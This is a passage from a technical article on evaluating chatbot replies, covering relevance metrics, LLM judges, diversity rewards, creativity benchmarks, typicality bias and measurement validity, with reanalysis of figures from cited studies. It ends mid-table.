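When DEB was trained with only random replies as bad examples, it rejected only 45.6% of the trick replies. Adding trick replies from 100 conversations to its training raised that figure to 70.9%. But RUBER-Large and BERT+DNN became much worse at spotting random replies when their only bad examples were trick ones. They seem to have learned the features of the bad examples they saw rather than how to recognize irrelevant replies in general.

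The 92.7% probably overstates what DEB learned. The trick replies averaged 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1, so length alone helps somewhat to tell them apart, and the test replies came from the same annotation project as the training replies. DailyDialog++ is also a weak test of useful tangents, because a second group of annotators removed or rewrote any trick reply that seemed borderline. This made the labels cleaner but left out cases like C. Still, one remaining trick reply to the push-up boast, "Are you asking me to do 40 squats?", could pass as a joke.

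Language models have since made trick replies easier to produce. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models in one evaluator, used GPT-4 to write such replies for two other collections of conversations.

### Relevance scores on different conversations

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz compared relevance metrics on four sets of conversations with human ratings of relevance. The replies in the sets came from different sources:

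- HUMOD: film dialogue, with the original line and a random one.
- Topical-Chat: replies from people and one type of chatbot.
- DailyDialog: replies from an early, fairly weak chatbot.
- FED: replies from people and two chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku.

These are the rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Metric | HUMOD | Topical-Chat | DailyDialog | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
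| Probability of the reply under GPT-2 | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| True-or-random classifier | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| FED's relevance score | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.15 |
| IDK | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

GRADE measures coherence, which overlaps with relevance. It did well on HUMOD, where half the replies are random lines, and on DailyDialog, the source of its training data. Its scores did not correlate with the ratings on Topical-Chat, where most replies were probably at least roughly on topic. This fits the idea that these metrics mainly detect a wrong topic, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

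Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz designed the last metric, IDK, which needs only one bad example: "i don't know." It learns to tell that sentence from real replies using features from the language model BERT. IDK's results varied less between sets than the other metrics' did, even though "I don't know" is often a relevant reply. This is probably because BERT had already been trained to distinguish a true next sentence from a random one, so IDK gets much of the benefit of training on random negatives.

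*PMIScore* (2026) takes another approach. It measures how much a conversation raises the probability of a reply, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(c,r)=\log\frac{P(r\mid c)}{P(r)}$$

"I see" is about equally likely after many messages, so it scores near zero. C should score well, because people rarely ask about a third time unless something keeps happening. If its probability is one in a million in general and one in ten thousand after the deadline message, its score is ln 100, or 4.6. But D could get the same score, since talk of deadlines also makes talk of tasks more likely. If D's probability rises from one in 100 trillion to one in a trillion, the ratio is again 100. The score depends only on this ratio, so it doesn't reflect how strange D is. *PMIScore* reports a high correlation with human ratings of relevance, but ratings of ordinary chatbot replies would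 include few sentences like D.

### How closely should a chatbot stick to the last message?

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, varied how closely a chatbot's replies followed the user's last message. Their chatbot wrote one word at a time, and they changed the score of each possible next word $w$:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log P(w\mid\text{conversation})+\lambda\cos(e_w,e_m)$$

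Here $e_w$ is the word's vector and $e_m$ is the vector for the user's last message. A positive λ favors words close in meaning to the message, and a negative λ favors distant ones. When a user asked whether the chatbot often went for coffee, λ = −10 produced "I am a musician." At λ = 11, the reply was almost entirely a list of drinks.

More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it from 1 to 4. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between a reply and the user's last message.

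| λ | Similarity | Enjoyment | Listening | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.48 | 2.84 | 3.14 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.88 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.10 | 2.69 | 2.70 |

No similarity setting did better than the unadjusted chatbot. In human conversations held out for validation, the average similarity between a reply and the message before it was 0.17, so ordinary conversation follows the last message quite loosely. An evaluator that gave higher scores for greater similarity would have given its highest score to the version people enjoyed least.

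The experiment doesn't establish how much digression people want, because changing λ also made the replies less sensible. That alone could explain most of the fall in enjoyment. The difference in enjoyment between λ = 0 and λ = 5 is also small enough to be due to chance. See and colleagues had checked 100 examples themselves and thought that λ = 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. The researchers suggest that, compared with them, crowdworkers were more bothered by slight nonsense and less bothered by bland, unrelated remarks.

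### Topic changes and LLM judges

An LLM judge can in principle make the inference that Grice described, but its instructions may discourage it. The judging prompt in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists "topic drift, tangents, or unrelated content" as things to avoid. By that standard, C and D have the same fault. *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on tutoring chatbots, instructs its judge to accept a reply that refers back to an earlier part of the conversation if this helps the student. The judge should fail a reply only if it moves to an unrelated topic, answers a different problem, or is so generic or random that it ignores the conversation. C would probably pass, since it takes up the word "again". Developers who want useful tangents could start with similar wording, although a judge may not apply it well.

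In the 2025 contest, students rated their own chatbot conversations for "proactivity", meaning whether the chatbot "actively and appropriately" moved the conversation along different topics. Scores from the organizers' Llama-3-8B had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the students' ratings, and the two competing teams' scores had correlations of −0.15 and 0.02. With 120 conversations, none of these is clearly different from zero.

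Mismatched definitions were again part of the problem. Mendonça and colleagues prompted Llama to judge whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs, which a chatbot can do without changing the subject. The ratings were also a narrow standard, because the test conversations came from only six participants. On relevance, which the students' form defined as addressing the context or query well, Llama scored 0.23 and the teams scored 0.08 and 0.07.

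A more recent test covers stronger judges than the contest's small models, but a different skill. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, gave 21 LLM judges pairs of conversations about documents in machine learning, biomedicine and finance. In each pair, one conversation contained a single planted flaw of one of seven types. Two of the types are close to the cases here:

- Evasion: the chatbot drifts around the main point and offers side details instead of the figures or terms the user needs.
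- No clarification: the user's question is ambiguous, but the chatbot picks one meaning instead of asking.

*RankJudge* treats a clarifying question as the right reply when the user was unclear. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. The judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, if the weakest judge had an even chance of getting a given pair right, the strongest would almost always get it right. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not close the gap, so better instructions may not be enough for a weaker model.

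These ratings combine all seven flaws, so a high-ranked judge isn't necessarily good at detecting evasion. In *RankJudge*, drifting from the question always counts as a mistake, so a judge could penalize every tangent without lowering its rating. A fair test of tangents would need pairs in which the less direct reply is better.

### Rewarding difference only above a threshold

Training on an evaluator's score can remove useful tangents altogether if direct answers always score a little higher. Rewarding replies simply for being different has the opposite problem, because random text would score highly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines the evaluator's score and the reward for difference with a quality gate, which gives credit for difference only to replies that are good enough.

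The method, MoDA, has a chatbot answer each prompt six times under different role numbers, such as "You are role 3". For each reply, it finds the most similar of the other five and calculates the distance between their vectors:

$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

A reward model also gives the reply a quality score $s_i$. The reply earns credit for $d_i$ only if $s_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, which comes from the reward model's scores for five replies by the original chatbot to the same prompt:

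$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average of those five scores, and α sets how strict the gate is. The total reward also includes a separate quality term and penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

A version that rewarded only difference produced the most varied replies, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the role numbers. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the small chatbot Qwen3-8B gave much more varied replies to open-ended requests under the full method (average distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48), and its average on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With reasoning on, replies to a set of creative prompts became still more varied, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the gate doesn't always protect quality.

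For the deadline message, the gate would have to pass B ("Pack for it like a short trip") and C but stop D, which it can do only if the reward model scores a useful tangent well above nonsense. The chatbot gets no credit for the fresh approach if C falls below the threshold, and it gets credit for being strange if D passes.

The threshold can also penalize unusual replies most heavily when the original chatbot is most repetitive. Suppose α is 0.5 and the reward model gives C a score of 2.5.

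- The original chatbot's replies score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The threshold is 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2, and C passes.
- The original chatbot always gives advice like A, with scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The threshold is 2.8 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 3.0) = 2.9, and C fails.

MoDA's reward model is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A model of the same type and size scored 98.4% on the staying-on-topic part of *RewardBench 2*, so MoDA's would probably catch an obviously unrelated reply, but that result doesn't show whether it would score C fairly. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that the reward model tends to favor long replies, which puts a seven-word question at a disadvantage. Another chatbot, GLM-4-9B, learned to add needless introductions during training, and removing them raised its quality score on the creative prompts by about 20%.

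Before using such a gate, a developer could have people label some useful tangents and some trick replies like those in DailyDialog++, then check which ones the reward model lets through.

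## Do evaluators recognise a creative answer?

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and appropriate. In the deadline example, B ("Pack for it like a short trip") qualifies if the metaphor is new and the user can take some advice from it. D ("Your other tasks can wait in Paris") is new but useless. The simplest creativity scores measure only newness, so D can score as high as B.

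### Counting unfamiliar phrases

N-gram novelty measures how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a very large collection of other text. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested a version that works word by word. For each word $w_i$, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the collection, and calculates how often $w_i$ comes next:

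$$P(w_i)=\frac{\text{count}(\text{preceding run}+w_i)}{\text{count}(\text{preceding run})}$$

If "like a short" occurs 1,000 times and "trip" follows it 50 times, "trip" has a probability of 0.05. The novelty of an expression with $N$ words is its perplexity, which rises as the words become less expected:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i)\right)^{-1/N}$$

If every word has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. The formula does not measure whether the expression makes sense. D could easily score above B, since "can wait in Paris" is probably a rarer sequence than "like a short trip".

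Saakyan and colleagues compared this score with the judgements of 26 professional writers, who read 100 passages of about 400 words. Half the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from OLMo and OLMo-2, language models whose training text is public. The writers said whether each marked expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests, a rule rather like the quality gate in MoDA.

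A rise of one standard deviation in the novelty score, on a logarithmic scale, nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter creative in only about 9% of ratings. This low figure partly reflects how rare creative expressions are. Writers called the marked expressions novel in only 7% of ratings. If 7% of all expressions were creative, even a perfect score would fill only 28% of the top quarter with them.

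The formula also misses ordinary words used well. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing how distant the narrator had become. A GPT-5 expression that included "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very high perplexity but failed the test of making sense in context.

In the human fiction, novel expressions fitted their context as well as familiar ones. In OLMo-2's text, each extra standard deviation of novelty cut the odds that an expression fitted by about 38%. Rewarding a chatbot for rare word sequences might therefore produce more strange phrases without many more good ones.

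An LLM judge can at least take meaning into account. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few examples and asked it to find the expressions the writers had called novel. Its F1 score was 41, compared with 10 for random picks. It was much worse at finding expressions that did not fit their context, with an F1 of 14 compared with 2 for random picks. A perfect score was not possible because writers differ in taste.

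The researchers then tried to predict which of two passages expert writers would prefer, using 450 comparisons between imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models. Passages were more likely to win if GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word in them (an odds ratio of 1.88) or if they had a higher Creativity Index, a published score based on n-gram novelty (1.66). Saakyan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches experts better than the index does. The evidence for a difference is weak, though, because adding GPT-5's score to a model that already used the index did not significantly improve its predictions.

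### Stories that Reddit readers liked

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they could learn to recognise creativity without anyone having to define it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like.

Votes depend on more than quality. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the later story had more. The preferred story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until this was true about half the time. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and their vote counts had to differ by at least 25%. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

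| Evaluator | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 73% |
| Generative reward model, with written reasoning | 72% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Scalar reward model | 78% |

Claude was the best of the judges that had not been trained on the votes, but reward models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters beat it after such training. The generative model was six points less accurate when it had to reason before judging, even though its training included reasoning written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

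Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. Small reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of less carefully selected pairs levelled off at 65% to 70%. Without the correction for length, the model strongly preferred longer stories.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. Reward models trained on these votes may have learned only what Reddit users like. To test whether other readers share these preferences, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowdworkers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude did no better than chance on this test. The reward model's advantage is modest, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest to tell apart.

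Developers now use LitBench's reward model to score creativity, but its results can differ sharply from other scores. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained two small chatbots to be less sycophantic and then measured their creativity. For one of them, Llama-3-8B, LitBench's model rated the new version's writing higher 88% of the time, but an LLM judge's score for creative writing rose only from 40.2 to 42.0.

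The Divergent Association Task is scored with a formula that averages the distances in meaning between a set of nouns. This formula and the LLM judge gave opposite results on whether ordinary fine-tuning made Llama more creative. Llama's score on the task rose slightly, from 81.6 to 82.1, while the judge's score for its writing fell sharply, from 40.2 to 30.5.

### When obvious errors are removed

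*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a different test. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by 20 language models. The researchers screened out texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

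Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models and suggests that reasoning before the verdict is the key. But 81.8% is the English score of a single model:

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
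| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The six scores average 64.6%. In English, the best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6%, about the same as the 14B generative model. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B clearly suits this test, but reasoning alone can't explain why, because the other two also reason before they choose. LLM judges with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage either, and in LitBench reasoning made a reward model worse.

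The average for scalar models is also uncertain. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out either row would raise the scalar average only to 53.5%. AceMath is also a reward model for math, so it is an odd choice for testing whether reward models recognize good writing.

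Ying and colleagues stress that the same model can score 18.2% in one genre and far higher in another. The 18.2% is for Chinese poetry, which seems to have only 11 pairs, because nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh. That would mean the model got two pairs right. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, so a score this low is not surprising among so many combinations of models and genres.

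The texts are not well matched for length, although the paper says they are. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians were much closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long preferred texts account for much of the gap. Preferred texts also varied three times as much in length as rejected ones. It would help to know how often the longer text was preferred, because always choosing the longer text might beat many of the evaluators.

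### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Two models judged both benchmarks, and both agreed with people less often on WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench, so the choice of judges doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on 71% of the LitBench pairs but only 49% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. For o4-mini, the figures were 70% and 57%. WritingPreferenceBench also includes product manuals and meeting minutes, but these don't explain the gap either, because agreement was even lower on its English fiction alone, at 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.5% for o4-mini.

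The texts may explain part of it. LitBench compares stories by different people, and many of the losing stories were dry or hard to follow. WritingPreferenceBench compares texts by language models, which tend to write in similar ways, after a filter has removed the clearest failures, so the remaining differences are closer to pure taste. Its annotators also applied a rubric that separates creative from predictable work, while the Reddit readers behind LitBench voted for what they enjoyed.

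Fein and colleagues also gave their judges more help. They wrote six prompts, including three that asked which story would get more Reddit votes, and used a separate set of pairs to choose the best prompt for each model family. Ying and colleagues used one standard prompt for every judge. LitBench's test stories date from 2023 onwards and were public, so some judges may have seen them in training, perhaps along with their votes.

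Some judges did worse than chance on WritingPreferenceBench. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50% to be the result of random guessing. Either it consistently favored qualities the annotators disliked, or it favored one position and the annotators' preferred text was more often in the other.

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) later built LongJudgeBench from several kinds of long text. Its creative part is a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it tests newer judges against existing human labels. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, which helps to separate a preference for a text from a preference for its position.

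If a judge picks the same position both times, it is right once and wrong once, so those pairs contribute 50% to its accuracy. Taking them out gives its agreement with people on the pairs where it stuck to its choice, shown in the last column:

| Judge | Agreement on all pairs | Changed its choice after a swap | Agreement where it did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
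| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Swapping the order of the two replies changed most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts. The rest agreed fairly well with the human annotators', though these were probably the easier pairs. A developer could use the model by discarding every verdict that changes after a swap, but this would leave 62% of pairs without an answer. Kimi-K2.6 nearly always chose the same reply in either order, but its choices had little to do with the annotators', so running it in both orders would not help much.

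The judges' average agreement was about 58%, only slightly higher than in the original study. Adding a rubric barely changed the average, although GPT-5.2 improved by 4.6 points. The larger Qwen3-Max did worse than Qwen3-32B, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of writing. More recent models could do better, but GPT-5.2's low score is a reason to test that rather than assume it.

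### Twenty-five opinions of each reply

Both benchmarks reduce people's opinions to one winner per pair, but Jiang and colleagues kept each person's rating. They collected 15 replies to each of 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a pun or a motto. Twenty-five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings.

The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from LLM judges, scores from reward models, and perplexity under 56 language models. Perplexity measures how unlikely a reply's words are under a given model, and lower perplexity counted as better.

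Across all 750 replies, the average rank correlation with human judgements was 0.36 for perplexity, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for LLM judges. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. GPT-4o reached 0.43 when asked about overall quality but only 0.33 when asked about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, a rubric that may not suit puns well.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at replies that people had rated about equally. Correlations fell sharply, and the researchers concluded that evaluators are poorly calibrated for replies of similar quality. But, as with ADEM's results for single sources, a narrower range of quality lowers any correlation by itself. If the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, a correlation $r$ should become

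$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

This assumes that the scores rise linearly with the ratings, with errors of constant size. In a bell curve, $u$ is 0.66 for the middle 80% of ratings and 0.30 for the middle 40%. The table compares the predicted values with the paper's results for the most similar 80% and 40% of replies in the whole pool.

| Evaluator | All replies | Similar 80%: found | Similar 80%: predicted | Similar 40%: found | Similar 40%: predicted |
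|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The predictions are rough, because the ratings may not follow a bell curve, but they account for most of the drop. The same errors matter more when the differences between replies are small, so the results don't show that evaluators become less accurate when replies are about equally good. This is still a practical problem, because someone choosing between B and a good rival metaphor is comparing replies of similar quality.

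How the researchers selected similar replies also mattered. When they picked the most similar 40% separately for each request, the correlations stayed at 0.34, 0.30 and 0.23, probably because average ratings still differed between requests.

They also report weaker agreement on replies that divided the raters, but this depends on how they measured disagreement. One measure was entropy, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Another was the share of raters who did not give the most common rating. These are the correlations for the 90 most disputed replies:

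| Evaluator | All replies | Disputed, by entropy | Disputed, by share outside the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The paper reports that its findings hold across methods, but by the second measure reward models did slightly better on disputed replies than on the full set. With 90 replies, any of these figures could be off by about 0.2. Only perplexity fell clearly on both measures. A reply can average close to 1 or 5 only if nearly everyone agrees, so disputed replies tend to have middling averages, and this narrower range probably lowers the correlations too. Averages also hide disagreement, so a judge fitted to one person's taste would have a clearer target.

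### How a taste for the familiar grows in training

The perplexity scores were not trained on human preferences, but on average they tracked people's ratings as well as the reward models did. People tended to give higher ratings to replies that were predictable to a language model. Some of those replies were no doubt better written. But if people also prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts, they have a typicality bias, which training can strengthen.

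Suppose a reward model has learned this bias. Its score for a reply $y$ is then the reply's quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, measured by the log-probability of the reply under the original chatbot:

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. As in the sycophancy example, τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and ideal training multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ before rescaling. Putting in the biased score gives

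$$P_{\text{after}}(y)\propto P_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}=P_{\text{before}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}\,e^{q(y)/\tau}$$

The bias therefore raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability towards replies that were already likely. Suppose the original chatbot answers the deadline message with A ("Ask your boss which tasks can wait") 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time, and both are equally good. If α equals τ, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 94% for A and 6% for B. If α is half of τ, the shares are 89% and 11%.

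A very weak bias can cut B's share by more than two thirds. With τ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and α also 0.1, A's bonus over B is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would learn this gap if people chose A over B about 53% of the time, a preference few developers would notice. B would have to beat A on quality by 0.14 to keep its original 20%.

Chatbots repeat themselves a great deal. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The study doesn't establish the cause. Typicality bias is one candidate, but shared training data could also lead different chatbots to the same metaphor.

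### Does training give judges the same taste?

Many LLM judges have had the same kind of training as the chatbots they score. If that training taught them to prefer predictable text, they would penalize any chatbot that learned to write less predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They credit Zhang and colleagues (2025) with naming typicality bias and tracing part of the loss of variety in trained models to it.

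They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published the versions from each stage of training. Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Untrained models can't follow instructions, so the researchers showed each judge two stories and the start of a sentence saying which was better, then read the probabilities it gave to A and B as the next word. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories.

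The models wrote more predictable stories after training. When scored by a model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) than the untrained version's, and those from the trained Zephyr versions were about 24% to 25% less surprising.

As judges, they hardly changed. Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted this equation for each judge:

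$$p_x=a+b\,(\text{surprise}_x-\text{surprise}_y)+c\,(\log\text{length}_x-\log\text{length}_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, so a negative $b$ means the judge prefers predictable stories. For OLMo-2, $b$ went from −0.057 before training to −0.069 after. On a typical pair, that adds about half a percentage point to the probability of choosing the more predictable story. For Zephyr, $b$ moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a larger shift, but the researchers put its upper limit at 2.7 percentage points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

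This doesn't contradict the derivation above, because typicality bias is a claim about the people whose choices train the chatbot, and this experiment tests whether the chatbot then applies the same preference when judging others' writing. The experiment also covered only two small models, and each pair compared stories from different training stages, which differed in more than predictability. Larger judges could still favor predictable text, and OLMo-2 leaned slightly that way before any of this training. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which fully trained LLM judges scored predictable text higher than people did.

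The word "creative" caused a bigger problem than predictability did. Before using a judge, the researchers tested whether it preferred real stories to copies with the words shuffled at least 80% of the time. Every version of the judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both untrained models passed and every trained one failed. One Zephyr version chose the shuffled copy 87% of the time.

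Perhaps these judges associate creativity with strangeness, which also raises n-gram novelty scores, though some always chose the option in the same position, whatever the text. Training also made the judges more sensitive to length and order.

A developer can run the same check on a larger judge in a few minutes, using the exact wording planned for the real evaluation. Scrambled text is an easy test because D is a grammatical sentence, so the check should also include fluent replies that make no sense in the conversation.

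## Can a vague quality be measured at all?

An LLM judge asked which of two stories is more "creative" will pick one, even if the one it picks has had its words shuffled. Judging whether a reply is "warm", "helpful" or "appropriate" carries the same risk. Social scientists face a similar problem with teaching ability and social status, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems.

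### From a word to a number

Suppose a developer wants to score how warm a chatbot's replies are. Getting from the word to a number takes four steps.

1. Say what the word means. Here, a warm reply shows attention to the user's situation and goodwill towards the user.
2. Choose signs that a rater can observe. The reply might mention something specific to this user, acknowledge a difficulty, and avoid blame.
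3. Score the signs, for example with one point each.
4. Check whether the total behaves as a measure of warmth should.

Social scientists call the second and third steps operationalization. The definition already affects which reply wins. For the deadline message, C ("Is this the third time this month?") gets a point for picking up the word "again", which A ("Ask your boss which tasks can wait") doesn't address. A developer who defined warmth as playful friendliness might prefer B ("Pack for it like a short trip"), and better arithmetic can't settle that difference.

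Even when a quality is clearly defined, the signs used to measure it may be badly chosen. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programs that used predicted costs to find the patients with the greatest needs and offer them extra care. Costs were a poor sign of need, even if the models predicted them well, because Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less in the past than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

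Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, which is whether a measurement captures the quality it is named after. For a warmth score, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do the signs cover everything "warm" means here, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other sound measures of warmth? |
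| Discriminant validity | Does it also rise with unrelated things, such as length? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts, such as whether users confide in the chatbot? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about warmth? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it, for example in training? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a score can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

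### Repeatable but wrong

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A judge that always picks the first reply is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdicts whenever it sees the same pairs in the same order. But if the better reply comes first in half the pairs, the judge will be right only half the time. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable of the 21 judges described earlier, came close to behaving this way.

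A simple model separates the two kinds of error:

$$\text{score}_i = t + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t$ is the true value, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error that changes from score to score. Averaging many scores shrinks the random error but does not change the bias. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, and men do so by more. The average height across a million profiles would be very stable but too high.

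Poor reliability still limits validity. If two rounds of human ratings correlate at only 0.5, even a judge that scored every reply at its true value could not be expected to correlate with one round above √0.5, or 0.71. It therefore makes sense to measure how consistently people rate a quality before concluding that a judge is at fault for not matching them.

### Can people do it?

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, ran the same large rating experiment twice. Crowdworkers chatted with a chatbot for at least ten turns about any topic they liked, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with seven statements, including that the conversation was fun and that the chatbot stayed on topic.

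Each worker talked to five ordinary chatbots and one deliberately bad one, which gave random replies with parts of other sentences spliced in. The researchers dropped workers whose ratings did not clearly separate the bad chatbot from the others. This removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The check doesn't require workers to agree with one another, so it allows for differences in taste. The researchers also rescaled each worker's ratings using that worker's average and spread, so harsh and generous raters counted equally.

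Across ten chatbots, the average scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. The correlation was 0.93 for fun and 0.95 for interest, so people can rate vague qualities very consistently when their scores are averaged for each chatbot. The exception was a statement that began "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot", which had a correlation of only 0.65 (the paper's text says over 0.7). This isn't because the chatbots scored too similarly on it, since their scores were more spread out than on fluency, which had a correlation of 0.96. Perhaps workers used different clues to decide what was obvious. But with only ten chatbots, the true correlation for this statement could be almost anything from 0 to 0.9.

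These correlations are for whole chatbots. Each chatbot's score averages roughly a hundred conversations, and the ten chatbots differed widely in quality. Correlations between pairs of workers who rated the same set of chatbots were most often between 0.6 and 0.7. That is respectable, but a developer couldn't rely on one person's opinion of one conversation.

Ji and colleagues also compared the human scores with BLEU-4 and found a correlation of −0.88. BLEU-4 always gives the same replies the same score, but it ranked these ten chatbots in almost the reverse of the human order.

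Even the numbers on the rating scale can affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The table shows absolute agreement between the students' and the judges' average ratings, measured with an intraclass correlation.

| Scale | All 150 items | 25 items from MT-Bench |
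|---|---|---|
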